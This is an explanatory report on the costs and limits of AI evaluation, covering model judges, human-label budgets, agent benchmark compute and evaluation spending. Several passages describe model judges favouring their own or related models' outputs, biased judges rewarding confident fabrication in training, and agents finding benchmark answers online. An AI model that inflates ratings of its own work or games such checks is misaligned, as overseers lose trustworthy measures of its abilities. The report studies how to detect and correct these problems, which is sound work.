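Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, correcting the judge's scores can save at most half of the human labels, however many items the judge scores.

Suppose a model gives 90 acceptable answers out of 100, and the judge makes ten mistakes, passing five bad answers and failing five good ones. It agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time, but only five of the ten answers it fails are bad. Its correlation with the clinicians' labels is 0.44, so each clinician label is worth only 1.25 labels without the judge. If the judge instead caught all ten bad answers and wrongly failed ten good ones, each label would be worth 1.8. For this second kind of judge, the figure approaches its limit of 2 as the model gets closer to perfect. The gain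 is limited because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model does, and those mistakes obscure the failures the developer wants to count.

High agreement therefore doesn't show that a judge can replace human ratings. The clinicians passed 90% of the answers, so a judge that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with them 90% of the time.

Such a judge can put models in the wrong order if its scores aren't corrected. Suppose it marks 100 yes-or-no questions by its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge counts each extra right answer as a mistake, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, though their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues show that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions when every model is right wherever the judge is. In a more realistic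 test, they had Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, mark the ten best models on a multiple-choice exam, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

The proof assumes that each score is yes or no, the human subset is a uniform random sample, and the corrected estimate is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the human verdict no more often than the model being evaluated succeeds. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for the prediction-powered estimate.

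The last assumption tends to hold for the newest models, because a developer that has just trained its best model has no better model to judge it with. Using the new model as its own judge doesn't help, since the limit also applies when the judge and the model are equally accurate. In the experiments, the best possible gain stayed below 2 almost everywhere. It rose above 2 on the exam when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities for a model 5% less accurate than itself. These models are all old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

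The assumption usually fails when two models are closely matched. The new model's score is then its share of wins, perhaps 55%, and a mediocre judge can agree with clinicians more often than that. The table above applies instead, and its results are hardly more encouraging.

The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 4, and if it makes a quarter as many, the limit is 8. A rubric can help by replacing "is this good advice?" with "does the answer tell the patient to stop driving after a seizure?" A reference answer can help even more, because the judge then only has to compare two texts.

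People still have to write the references. Having clinicians write 500 of them, at 20 minutes each, would cost about $43,000 with overhead. The developer then pays for the human work once, up front, instead of for each version tested, which makes sense if it expects to test many versions on the same questions.

Dorner and colleagues point out that their result applies to any cheap, biased rater, including a person. If the medical developer used its $5.20 annotators in place of clinicians, it would have to correct their verdicts in the same way. If those annotators were less accurate than the model, they could not save more than half of the clinicians' work either.

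### Choosing what people label

The developer still has to decide how many items to send to clinicians. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the cheapest share for a given precision:

share for people = √((judge's cost ÷ human's cost) × E ÷ (V − E))

Here V is the variance of the human scores and E is the judge's average squared error. If E is close to or above V, people should label every item.

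With a correlation of 0.5 and the best weight, E is three quarters of V. If each comparison costs 4 cents from the judge and $86.67 from a clinician, the best share of questions to give clinicians as well is about 4%. To match the precision of 784 comparisons by clinicians, the developer would run the judge on roughly 16,000 questions and have clinicians compare the answers to about 600 of them, which would cost 23% less.

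But the calculation leaves out the cost of questions. They might be free if users have already asked them and agreed to their use. If the developer has to pay $20 for each new question, the judge's cost should include that $20 for every item it rates. The best share for people then rises to 83%, and the saving from using a judge falls below 1%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also vary the chance of a human check from item to item. Their method estimates how uncertain the judge is about each item, gives uncertain items a higher chance and always sends the most uncertain ones to people. To keep the result unbiased, it divides the difference between the human and judge ratings by that chance. If an item had a one-in-four chance of a check, the difference counts four times.

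Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Estimating the win rate to within a typical error of 5 percentage points takes at most 100 expensive ratings without a judge. The method needed about 40% of the usual budget, a saving of more than a factor of two, but the test used no human ratings. The expensive rating was the majority of ten verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small model fine-tuned to predict those verdicts, so their good agreement is unsurprising. The method's settings also came from earlier comparisons of other models.

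A second dataset had human labels for whether an answer was both correct and supported by a document. The researchers used 200 labels to find the settings, and the later savings were smaller. Choosing items by uncertainty was barely better than choosing them at random, because the cheap rater estimated its own uncertainty poorly. For a developer's first evaluation, a fixed random share is probably good enough.

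Metric Match, described earlier, has a narrower use because it measures the judge, not the evaluated model. Unell and colleagues tested it on four datasets with 15 kinds of rating, such as coherence or surprise, using 5 to 50 human labels out of 300. The 32.5% saving in labels is an average over many trials. A developer will normally run Metric Match only once, and in single trials it gave a more accurate estimate than a random batch only 53.8% of the time. It also deliberately selects a non-random batch, so the developer can't safely reuse those labels in the correction formula.

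A simpler way to get more information from the same judge is to ask for probabilities instead of verdicts. A judge can give the same verdict when it is 51% sure and when it is 99% sure, but the second verdict is more informative. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two approaches using GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. It used social science data to estimate regression coefficients, such as the difference in how opinionated news sentences are in left-leaning and centrist outlets.

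| Texts | Main budget of human labels | Labels saved by using probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3,575 news sentences | 500 (five each for 100 sentences) | 5.7% to 11.9% |
| 2,974 online comments | 300 comments | about 0% to 5.7% |
| 4,271 reports of protests | 450 | 6.8% to 11.1% |

The savings come from tests at selected smaller budgets and add to what the judge's plain verdicts already saved. The combined saving is larger. The errors that Wang and Li report at the main budgets suggest that adding Claude Sonnet 5's probabilities to human labels was equivalent to having roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as many human labels. Without human correction, the probabilities beat plain verdicts in only five of nine comparisons, so they are useful mainly as an addition to human labels.

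### Judges do worst where people differ

On UPHELD, the set of scripted conversations with five human ratings for each reply, model judges were more likely to get an item wrong when people disagreed about it. Subasic and colleagues found that a yes-or-no judge matched the most common human rating on 93% of items when all five people gave that rating, 80% when three or four did, and 75.5% when only two did. For a judge that used a five-point scale, the match rate fell from 63% when all five people agreed to 34% when only two did.

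A judge's overall accuracy therefore depends on how many easy items the test contains. If the medical developer tests its judge on questions with obvious answers, the measured accuracy will be higher than the judge's accuracy on questions where doctors disagree, which are often the ones it hired doctors for.

The judges' correlations with people were also low. The best judge reached 0.40 on whether a reply's content matched the scriptwriter's, which would make one human label worth about 1.2 labels used without a judge. A simple measure of how similar the two texts are reached 0.58, or about 1.5 labels. This measure needs no judge, but it does need a reference reply written by a person, which UPHELD has. Asking the yes-or-no judge to explain its verdict lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.23. Subasic and colleagues combined several measures and got up to 0.63, but the combination did much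 worse on other datasets. A developer should test a few cheap measures against its own human labels before it pays for an elaborate judge.

### Self-preference, length and training

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) measured it in models that handle images as well as text, and found it in every judge tested. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Judges can also favour related models. Among judges built on Qwen models, nine of the 12 scores for how one model rated another showed a bias towards the related model. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro reference answers changed its bias significantly, so a developer should measure the bias with the references it will actually use.

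A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) separates justified preferences from unjustified ones by using labels from models outside the comparison. This is cheaper than asking people, but the outside models may prefer the same answers as the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies the causes of self-preference bias in open-ended tasks and tries to reduce it by changing the style of the answers and the post-training data.

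Human labels correct a judge's self-preference without anyone having to explain it, but only for the models whose outputs were labeled. If the judge overrates the new medical model by 7 points and the old one by 2, a correction measured on the old one will leave the new one's score 5 points too high. Dorner and colleagues warn against measuring the judge's error once and applying it to every later version, because the error can vary widely from model to model, although doing so would save nearly all the clinicians' time.

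Correcting a judge for length can remove real differences in quality along with bias, as Arena's style control can, so the developer should test any such correction against human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that a length correction helped on a dataset where the human verdicts didn't favour length, but hurt on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where length had a correlation of 0.79 with people's quality scores.

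These biases become more serious when a model trains on a judge's verdicts. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers now use judges to reward models during reinforcement learning and to filter synthetic training data. Training then tends to reinforce any habit that the judge overrates. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that biased judges reward confident fabrication that fits their assumptions. This is an argument about incentives, and the size of the effect in practice is unclear.

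Suppose a judge overrates the medical model by 3 points before the model is trained with the judge's scores as rewards, and by 10 points afterwards. A developer that still subtracts 3 points will report a 7-point gain even if clinicians see no improvement. The developer should collect new human labels after the training and use a different judge for evaluation than for rewards. A judge from another model family would be better still, since related models may share weaknesses.

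### When a company's models rate its own progress

The ratings in Anthropic's index of research automation need checking. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

Deciding whether a model led a piece of research or only did much of the work takes judgement, and people who took part might disagree. The evidence on self-preference is a reason to worry that Claude models would overrate Claude's part, but it concerns answers to prompts, and ratings of research work could err in either direction. A small bias can't explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, but an error of several percentage points would still matter to anyone extrapolating from it.

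Checking the models' ratings would not be very expensive. If people rated a random 300 pieces of the August work without seeing those ratings, they could measure a share of 26% to within about 5 points. They would also need to rate a sample from February, because the type of work may have changed between the two months, and the judge's error may have changed as a result. The raters would have to understand the research, which is a reason to use Anthropic's staff, but an outsider should draw the sample and include some raters from elsewhere.

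People have to be involved in checking a model judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of AI agents that improve themselves, human experts scored 15 of 54 folders of code, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The judges' reported accuracy therefore mostly measures agreement with another model of the same family, as the paper acknowledges.

### Which items people still have to judge

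Human raters should judge every item on which a single mistake could change the decision, and a random sample of the rest. The sample should include a larger share of the items on which the model judge is unsure or human raters tend to disagree, and the developer should draw a new sample for each model it evaluates. Every group of items should have some chance of a human check, because errors in a group that people never check would go unnoticed.

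Suppose the medical developer has 5,000 questions from users. In 100 of them, a wrong answer could seriously harm someone, so clinicians compare the answers to all 100. The judge's verdicts are high-confidence for 4,000 of the rest and low-confidence for 900. Clinicians check 5% of the high-confidence group, where each correction counts 20 times, and 25% of the low-confidence group, where each counts four times. The total is 525 comparisons, which cost about $45,500 and take the 20 specialists less than two weeks. If the judge is badly wrong on the high-confidence group, the developer can have clinicians check more than 5% of it for the next version.

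On some tasks, model judges can replace few human ratings. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on the decisions of European executives, tried one leading model as a judge and immediately reproduced the biases known from other studies. The paper describes human evaluation as the best method for such open-ended work. It also warns that newer models become harder to add over time, as the experts who judged the earlier ones become unavailable. A developer that will need fresh human labels for every version should therefore keep its panel under contract between evaluations and have new members judge some of the old items to check whether the judging standard has changed.

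## What automated evaluations cost in computing

If a script can mark a test, the medical developer doesn't need raters or a model judge, but it still pays for computing, which can be little. A multiple-choice exam with 1,000 questions costs $15 at 1,500 tokens per question and $10 per million tokens. The cost is higher if the developer turns its model into an agent that reads a patient's records, looks up guidelines and orders tests in a simulated hospital. If the agent takes dozens of steps and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, trying 200 tasks once costs $1,000 at the same price per token.

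Some tasks also have the agent train models or run experiments on GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI. The general formula is:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × (tokens × price per token + GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour) + grading

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for agents. They made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Costs varied widely, partly because Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. The average cost of a run ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive.

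In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected the costs of single runs from the same leaderboard. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, the median run cost $140 and the most expensive cost $2,829. These figures don't include caching discounts for text that the model has already processed. Spending more didn't guarantee a better score. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one agent answered 28.5% of GAIA questions correctly in a run that cost $2,828, while another answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686.

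The table below gives the same article's costs for HELM, RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench, assuming $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip and $1.50 for the less powerful A10.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model, 42 kinds of task | $85 to $10,926 in provider fees |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 questions | $140 (median) to $2,829 |
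| RE-Bench | One agent, seven research problems, 56 to 336 H100-hours | $140 to $840 for chips alone |
| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions, 1,800 A10-hours | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to replicate | About $9,500 |
| FrontierMath Erdős (2026) | One model, 68 unsolved maths problems | About $20,000 |

The first release of HELM, now mainly of historical interest, cost about $100,000 for 30 models. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce each paper's results from scratch, which costs about $400 per paper in model use. A model judge then checks the work against a detailed rubric. With o3-mini as the judge, grading costs another $66 per paper, or $1,320 for all 20 papers. With the stronger o1, grading would cost about $830 per paper, about twice as much as running the agent.

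Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids paying for a judge by requiring answers in Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check. Its 68 open problems come from those collected in the name of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast the automatic check with First Proof, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 ordinary written proofs and would have to start again for every new system. The automatic check saves referees' time partly by making the model do more work, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An AI-generated proof of an earlier Erdős problem took up 18 pages, and its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code.

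*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives each model one attempt per problem, ending after $300 or 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in its benchmark run, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more problems. All of Astra's attempts together cost over $220,000. Based on the published cost of each solution, the successful attempts accounted for at most about $5,400 of that, so almost all the money went on failed attempts, which nobody could have identified in advance.

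### Repeating every run

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single attempt is weak evidence. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because they couldn't afford more. Running every evaluation eight times would have raised the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Repeated runs can change an evaluation's results considerably. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a result from τ-bench, a customer-service test, in which an agent's success rate was 60% on a single run but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of passing every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on fewer than 2% of them (0.6⁸). So it passed some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or never, which a single run could not have shown.

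As with raters, a developer that only wants an average score usually gets more from extra tasks than from repeats. On 50 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. If half of the variation comes from differences between tasks, running all 50 eight times reduces the error to about 5 points. Running 400 different tasks once each, at the same cost, reduces it to about 2.4. But the developer needs repeats to find out whether the medical agent orders the wrong drug once in every eight attempts at the same task.

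Repeating a faulty test also multiplies the waste. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing agents on τ-bench before they discovered that the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, contained examples from the test. They had to discard the results. The developer should therefore read the records of a few attempts before paying for the rest.

### Scores depend on the computing budget

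Evaluators usually limit how many tokens or steps an agent can use on a task. This keeps costs down, but an agent that reaches the limit before finishing scores zero, even if it could have solved the task with a higher limit.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how much difference this makes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. When an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. It could also submit more than one answer per attempt. In half of the attempts, the researchers told it whether each submission was correct.

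| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
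| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens raised scores on the two software benchmarks only slightly because their usual limits are already high. (Where published limits vary, the table uses the highest.) AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Extra tokens hardly helped on HealthBench either, even though its usual limit is tiny, so the developer can probably keep that limit for ordinary medical questions.

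The gains on the first two benchmarks should be treated with some caution. FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, and its gain varied a lot between models. Models could also make up to 999 submissions and received credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether they were right and 8.3 when they weren't. A user with no answer key would not know which of several answers to trust.

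The clearest evidence that agents solve more tasks when given more tokens comes from cybersecurity, where an agent can usually tell whether its attack worked. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, for about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 cyber tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

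A low token limit understates agents' abilities most on long tasks, because agents need more tokens for work that takes people longer. AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so testing with a low limit can understate the pace of progress as well as current ability.

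Even so, AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token limit when tracking this trend. Without the limit, the latest models solve so much of the test that their time horizons can't be calculated. The low limit makes models comparable, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

An attempt in AISI's study with Irregular cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but an evaluation needs many attempts. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Higher success rates also get increasingly expensive, because each doubling of the token limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points. If a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling adds about 5 points, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

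Larger computing budgets don't always raise scores. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a setting that made the model reason more gave the same or lower accuracy. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but brought no meaningful gain on a defensive test, where agents often kept searching after they had missed the important clue. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hardly improved even on Cybench when given many more tokens. AISI's results suggest that newer models make better use of a large budget, so a limit that was high enough for a developer's last model may be too low for its next one.

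A developer can run one set of long attempts, record when each success happened, and calculate the score at any lower token limit, so it doesn't have to pay for a separate test at each limit. If the score is still rising at the end, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The developer can also calculate the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This often falls at first as the limit rises, then increases once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail. On the Erdős problems, Astra's benchmark run cost about $10,000 per problem solved, and all its attempts together cost about $44,000 per problem solved. The three extra problems may still be worth the higher price if the developer wants to know what the model can do at all.

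Scores also depend on how the developer divides the token budget between attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that models solved 42% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam with one long attempt, and 61% with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens, where one success was enough to count the question as solved. Splitting the tokens this way made little difference on FrontierMath, and some of the newest models did worse.

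### Falling prices

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that a result that costs $44,000 per problem is useful as a forecast, even though hardly anyone would pay that much. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's on a set of PhD-level science questions, had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. At the slowest of those rates, a cyberattack that costs $60 in tokens today would cost less than $7 in a year, and at the fastest, about 7 cents. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, but without it, people would find out what a model can do only when many users could already afford to use that ability.

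The range is too wide to predict when a particular ability will become cheap, and Cottier is unsure whether prices will keep falling this fast. But even the slowest rate in the range is a reason to test with a budget well above what most users would spend today.

Evaluators can't wait for their bills to fall, because they have to test the newest models, which may use more tokens and cost more per token. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives an example from early 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis spent $109 to run seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1, an early reasoning model. Running o1 took eight times as many tokens, and each token cost about three times as much.

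### Smaller tests and shared results

The biggest savings are on fixed question sets, where many questions don't help evaluators compare models because nearly every model gets them right or nearly every model gets them wrong. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites research that cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, replaced the 14,000 questions of the MMLU exam with 100 and estimated the full score to within about 2%. Evaluators can also give every model a small test and run the full test only on the leaders, whose scores are often too close for a small test to separate.

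Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, so there is less to cut. Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share *p* of agents solve a task, the information it gives about their relative ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when half of them succeed, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only about 0.05 when 5% succeed. Across seven benchmarks, the method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which would reduce the computing needed for a run by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. (*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this to between 2 and 3.5.) Even in the least favourable type of comparison, the best reduced tests ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly.

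The method preserves rankings much better than scores, so it can't establish whether a model has reached a particular level of ability. It also removes the hardest tasks, which a safety tester most wants to see a new model try. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark after a big jump in ability. The method also requires first running five to ten agents on the full benchmark. The saving is smaller than the cost of repeating runs. If the Holistic Agent Leaderboard dropped 63% of its tasks, the overall reduction Ndzomga achieved, and ran the rest eight times, it would still cost about $118,000.

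There is almost no general way to save money when the test involves training a model. Testing a new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, means training it on 16 datasets with five settings each, for 12 hours per setting. That takes 960 hours on an H100 chip, or about $2,400. An evaluator could use fewer datasets, but would then learn less about where the design works. PaperBench has a cheaper version, at about $4,200, that skips running the agent's code, so it no longer shows whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

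Sharing results saves money on every kind of test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run much the same evaluation because the others published only a final score. It promotes a common file format, Every Eval Ever, so that others can reuse detailed results. Ndzomga's study, for example, depended on two leaderboards that publish every agent's result on every task. Using a result twice halves the cost per use, but Ndzomga's method already saves about as much on agent benchmarks. The article therefore overstates the benefit when it claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking tests combined. But sharing also works for tests that are hard to shrink, like The Well.

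Shared results can go out of date without anyone noticing. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI replaced its version of DeepSeek R1 without changing the name, so results from before and after aren't comparable. Publishing complete records can also spoil a test by giving future agents more places to find the answers. On a web research benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had come across the correct answers online. An evaluator could publish scores and costs for every task immediately, and give full records only to researchers who agree not to repost them.

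### Who can afford to check

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* warns that money now limits academics, journalists and public AI safety institutes before technical skill does. Running PaperBench three times on each of six models would cost about $171,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had grants and free model use from OpenAI, but still skipped one run of Claude Opus 4.1 because it would have cost about $20,000. The run would also have taken four months without special permission, because Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month.

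The warning is less convincing for well-funded public bodies. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI involved almost 24,000 attempts, more than the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and many of them had limits of 10 million tokens or more. A university department or a newspaper can afford far less testing. If only developers can afford the most expensive tests, the public has to trust the results they report.

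Outsiders don't need to repeat every test, though. If a developer publishes its tasks, settings and complete records, a university could choose four of PaperBench's 20 papers at random and repeat them for about $1,900. It could also check the records for signs of cheating or faulty scoring without running the agent. Kapoor and colleagues found the leaked test examples by having language models search their records, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

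This works only if the developer ran a good test. If the developer stopped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, its records can't show what the model would have done with 50 million. An outsider who suspects the limit was too low has to pay for longer attempts or persuade the developer to run them.

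## What share of spending evaluation takes now

The automated tests described so far cost anything from $15 for a multiple-choice exam to more than $220,000 for GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems. Whether a bill like that is large depends on what the developer spends on everything else, so budget arguments usually turn on a percentage:

evaluation share = evaluation spending ÷ a stated total

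Suppose the medical developer's final training run cost $100 million. Before release, it runs 20 benchmarks eight times each, at $10,000 per run, and spends $500,000 on human testing. Evaluation costs 20 × 8 × $10,000 + $500,000, or $2.1 million, which is 2.1% of the cost of the final training run. All these figures are assumptions, though $10,000 is close to the price of a PaperBench run.

Evaluation's share falls quickly once the total includes the work that led up to the final run. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put development compute, including evaluation, at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with a median of about 2.2. But their evidence came mostly from GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, language models from 2020 to 2022, and newer estimates are much higher. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured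 the compute behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, at 5.6 times that of the final runs, excluding synthetic data. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a factor of about 10.4, partly because it covers all of the company's research compute.

| Total | Multiple of the final run | Amount | Share taken by $2.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 1 | $100 million | 2.1% |
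| Development compute, 2024 estimate | 2.2 | $220 million | 0.95% |
| Development compute, as for Olmo 3 | 5.6 | $560 million | 0.4% |
| All research compute, as for OpenAI in 2024 | 10.4 | $1.04 billion | 0.2% |

These totals cover only computing, but the $2.1 million includes $0.5 million for human testing. Without the human testing, evaluation comes to 1.6% of the cost of the final run.

### Staff, chip prices and the edge of evaluation

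Cottier and colleagues estimated that research and development staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra when their equity was included, and 19% to 33% when it was not. If staff account for 40% of the medical developer's costs, adding them to its $220 million of development compute brings the total to about $367 million and lowers the evaluation share to 0.6%.

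But some of those staff work on evaluation. Employing twenty people for a year would cost $6.6 million at $330,000 each, the figure Cottier and colleagues use as typical pay. That would raise the evaluation bill to $8.7 million and the share to 2.4%. A developer that counts all its staff in the total but none in the evaluation bill would understate the share by a factor of four.

Evaluation's share also depends on how the chips are priced. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting electricity and the value the chips lost during use. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, and buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost $800 million. The $2.1 million evaluation would be 5% of the $40 million estimate and 0.3% of the hardware's purchase price.

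It is harder to decide which evaluation costs to count. The $2.1 million covers only the released model. Running the 20 benchmarks once on each of 100 checkpoints and experimental models would add $20 million, or about 9% of the developer's $220 million in development compute. The developer would probably use cheaper tests for most of these models, but it might also have thousands of them to test.

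Some training work involves the same kind of computation as evaluation. For Olmo 3, the developers ran a model on training problems, measured how often it passed, and threw out the problems that were too easy to teach it anything. Morrison and colleagues count this under data generation. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote long answers and a program scored them, as in a benchmark, but the scores were used to train the model. For the larger model, producing those answers took 87% of the energy used in the stages that only the reasoning version went through. All of this is training if work is classified by purpose, but a company that classified it by type of computation could report a far larger evaluation share without running any more tests.

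Conversely, most companies would probably book some evaluation work as research. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Olmo team analysed 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 outside models solely to improve evaluation. The team wanted to work out which tests measure similar abilities, so that their scores could be averaged.

### What company accounts reveal

Epoch AI has published the most detailed outside estimates of what AI companies spend on computing. For OpenAI in 2024, it started from press reports of documents the company had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research computing. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and about $5 billion for research and training together.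 If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the combined total would be $6 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, and evaluation could be in either.

Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research and development computing in 2025. According to Epoch AI's work on who uses AI chips, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Neither figure lists evaluation spending separately.

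For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates total expenses of $9.7 billion. Of this, $4.1 billion went on research and development computing and $2.7 billion on running models for users, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. If Anthropic had said that it spent 1% on evaluation, it could have meant $41 million of research computing or $97 million of all expenses. (Epoch calls the estimates somewhat speculative, because they rest on press reports of the company's own projections.)

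Public companies have to disclose more than private ones. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that listed in January 2026, report staff costs separately. These were $48 million of MiniMax's $314 million in expenses over nine months, and $72 million of Z.ai's $312 million over six. But Epoch's breakdown of their accounts has no line for evaluation either. Computing for evaluation is presumably counted under research and development, evaluators' salaries under staff costs, and payments to outside raters perhaps under "other".

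Anthropic's registration statement for its own listing became public on October 26, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It puts computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), worked out how that divides:

| Use of computing, first half of 2026 | Amount | Share |
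|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
| Free access to Claude (estimate) | at most $640 million | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |

The last row presumably includes evaluation, along with employees' everyday use of Claude. One percent of that row is $59 million, which would pay for the medical developer's $2.1 million evaluation 28 times in six months. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides computing between training, research and serving.

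*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models whether extra computing for safety research should come from customers or from research on more capable models. Capability research becomes the cheaper source once it takes more than about 64% of the total, however much computing customers could use later. Gan compares this threshold with accounts that put at least 73% of a company's computing spending outside paying customers. But for Anthropic, that 73% includes free users, employees' use of Claude, and safety research and evaluation. Without free access, the minimum is 66%, and a few points of internal use and safety work would bring the minimum for capability research below 64%. The accounts therefore can't establish whether Anthropic is above the threshold.

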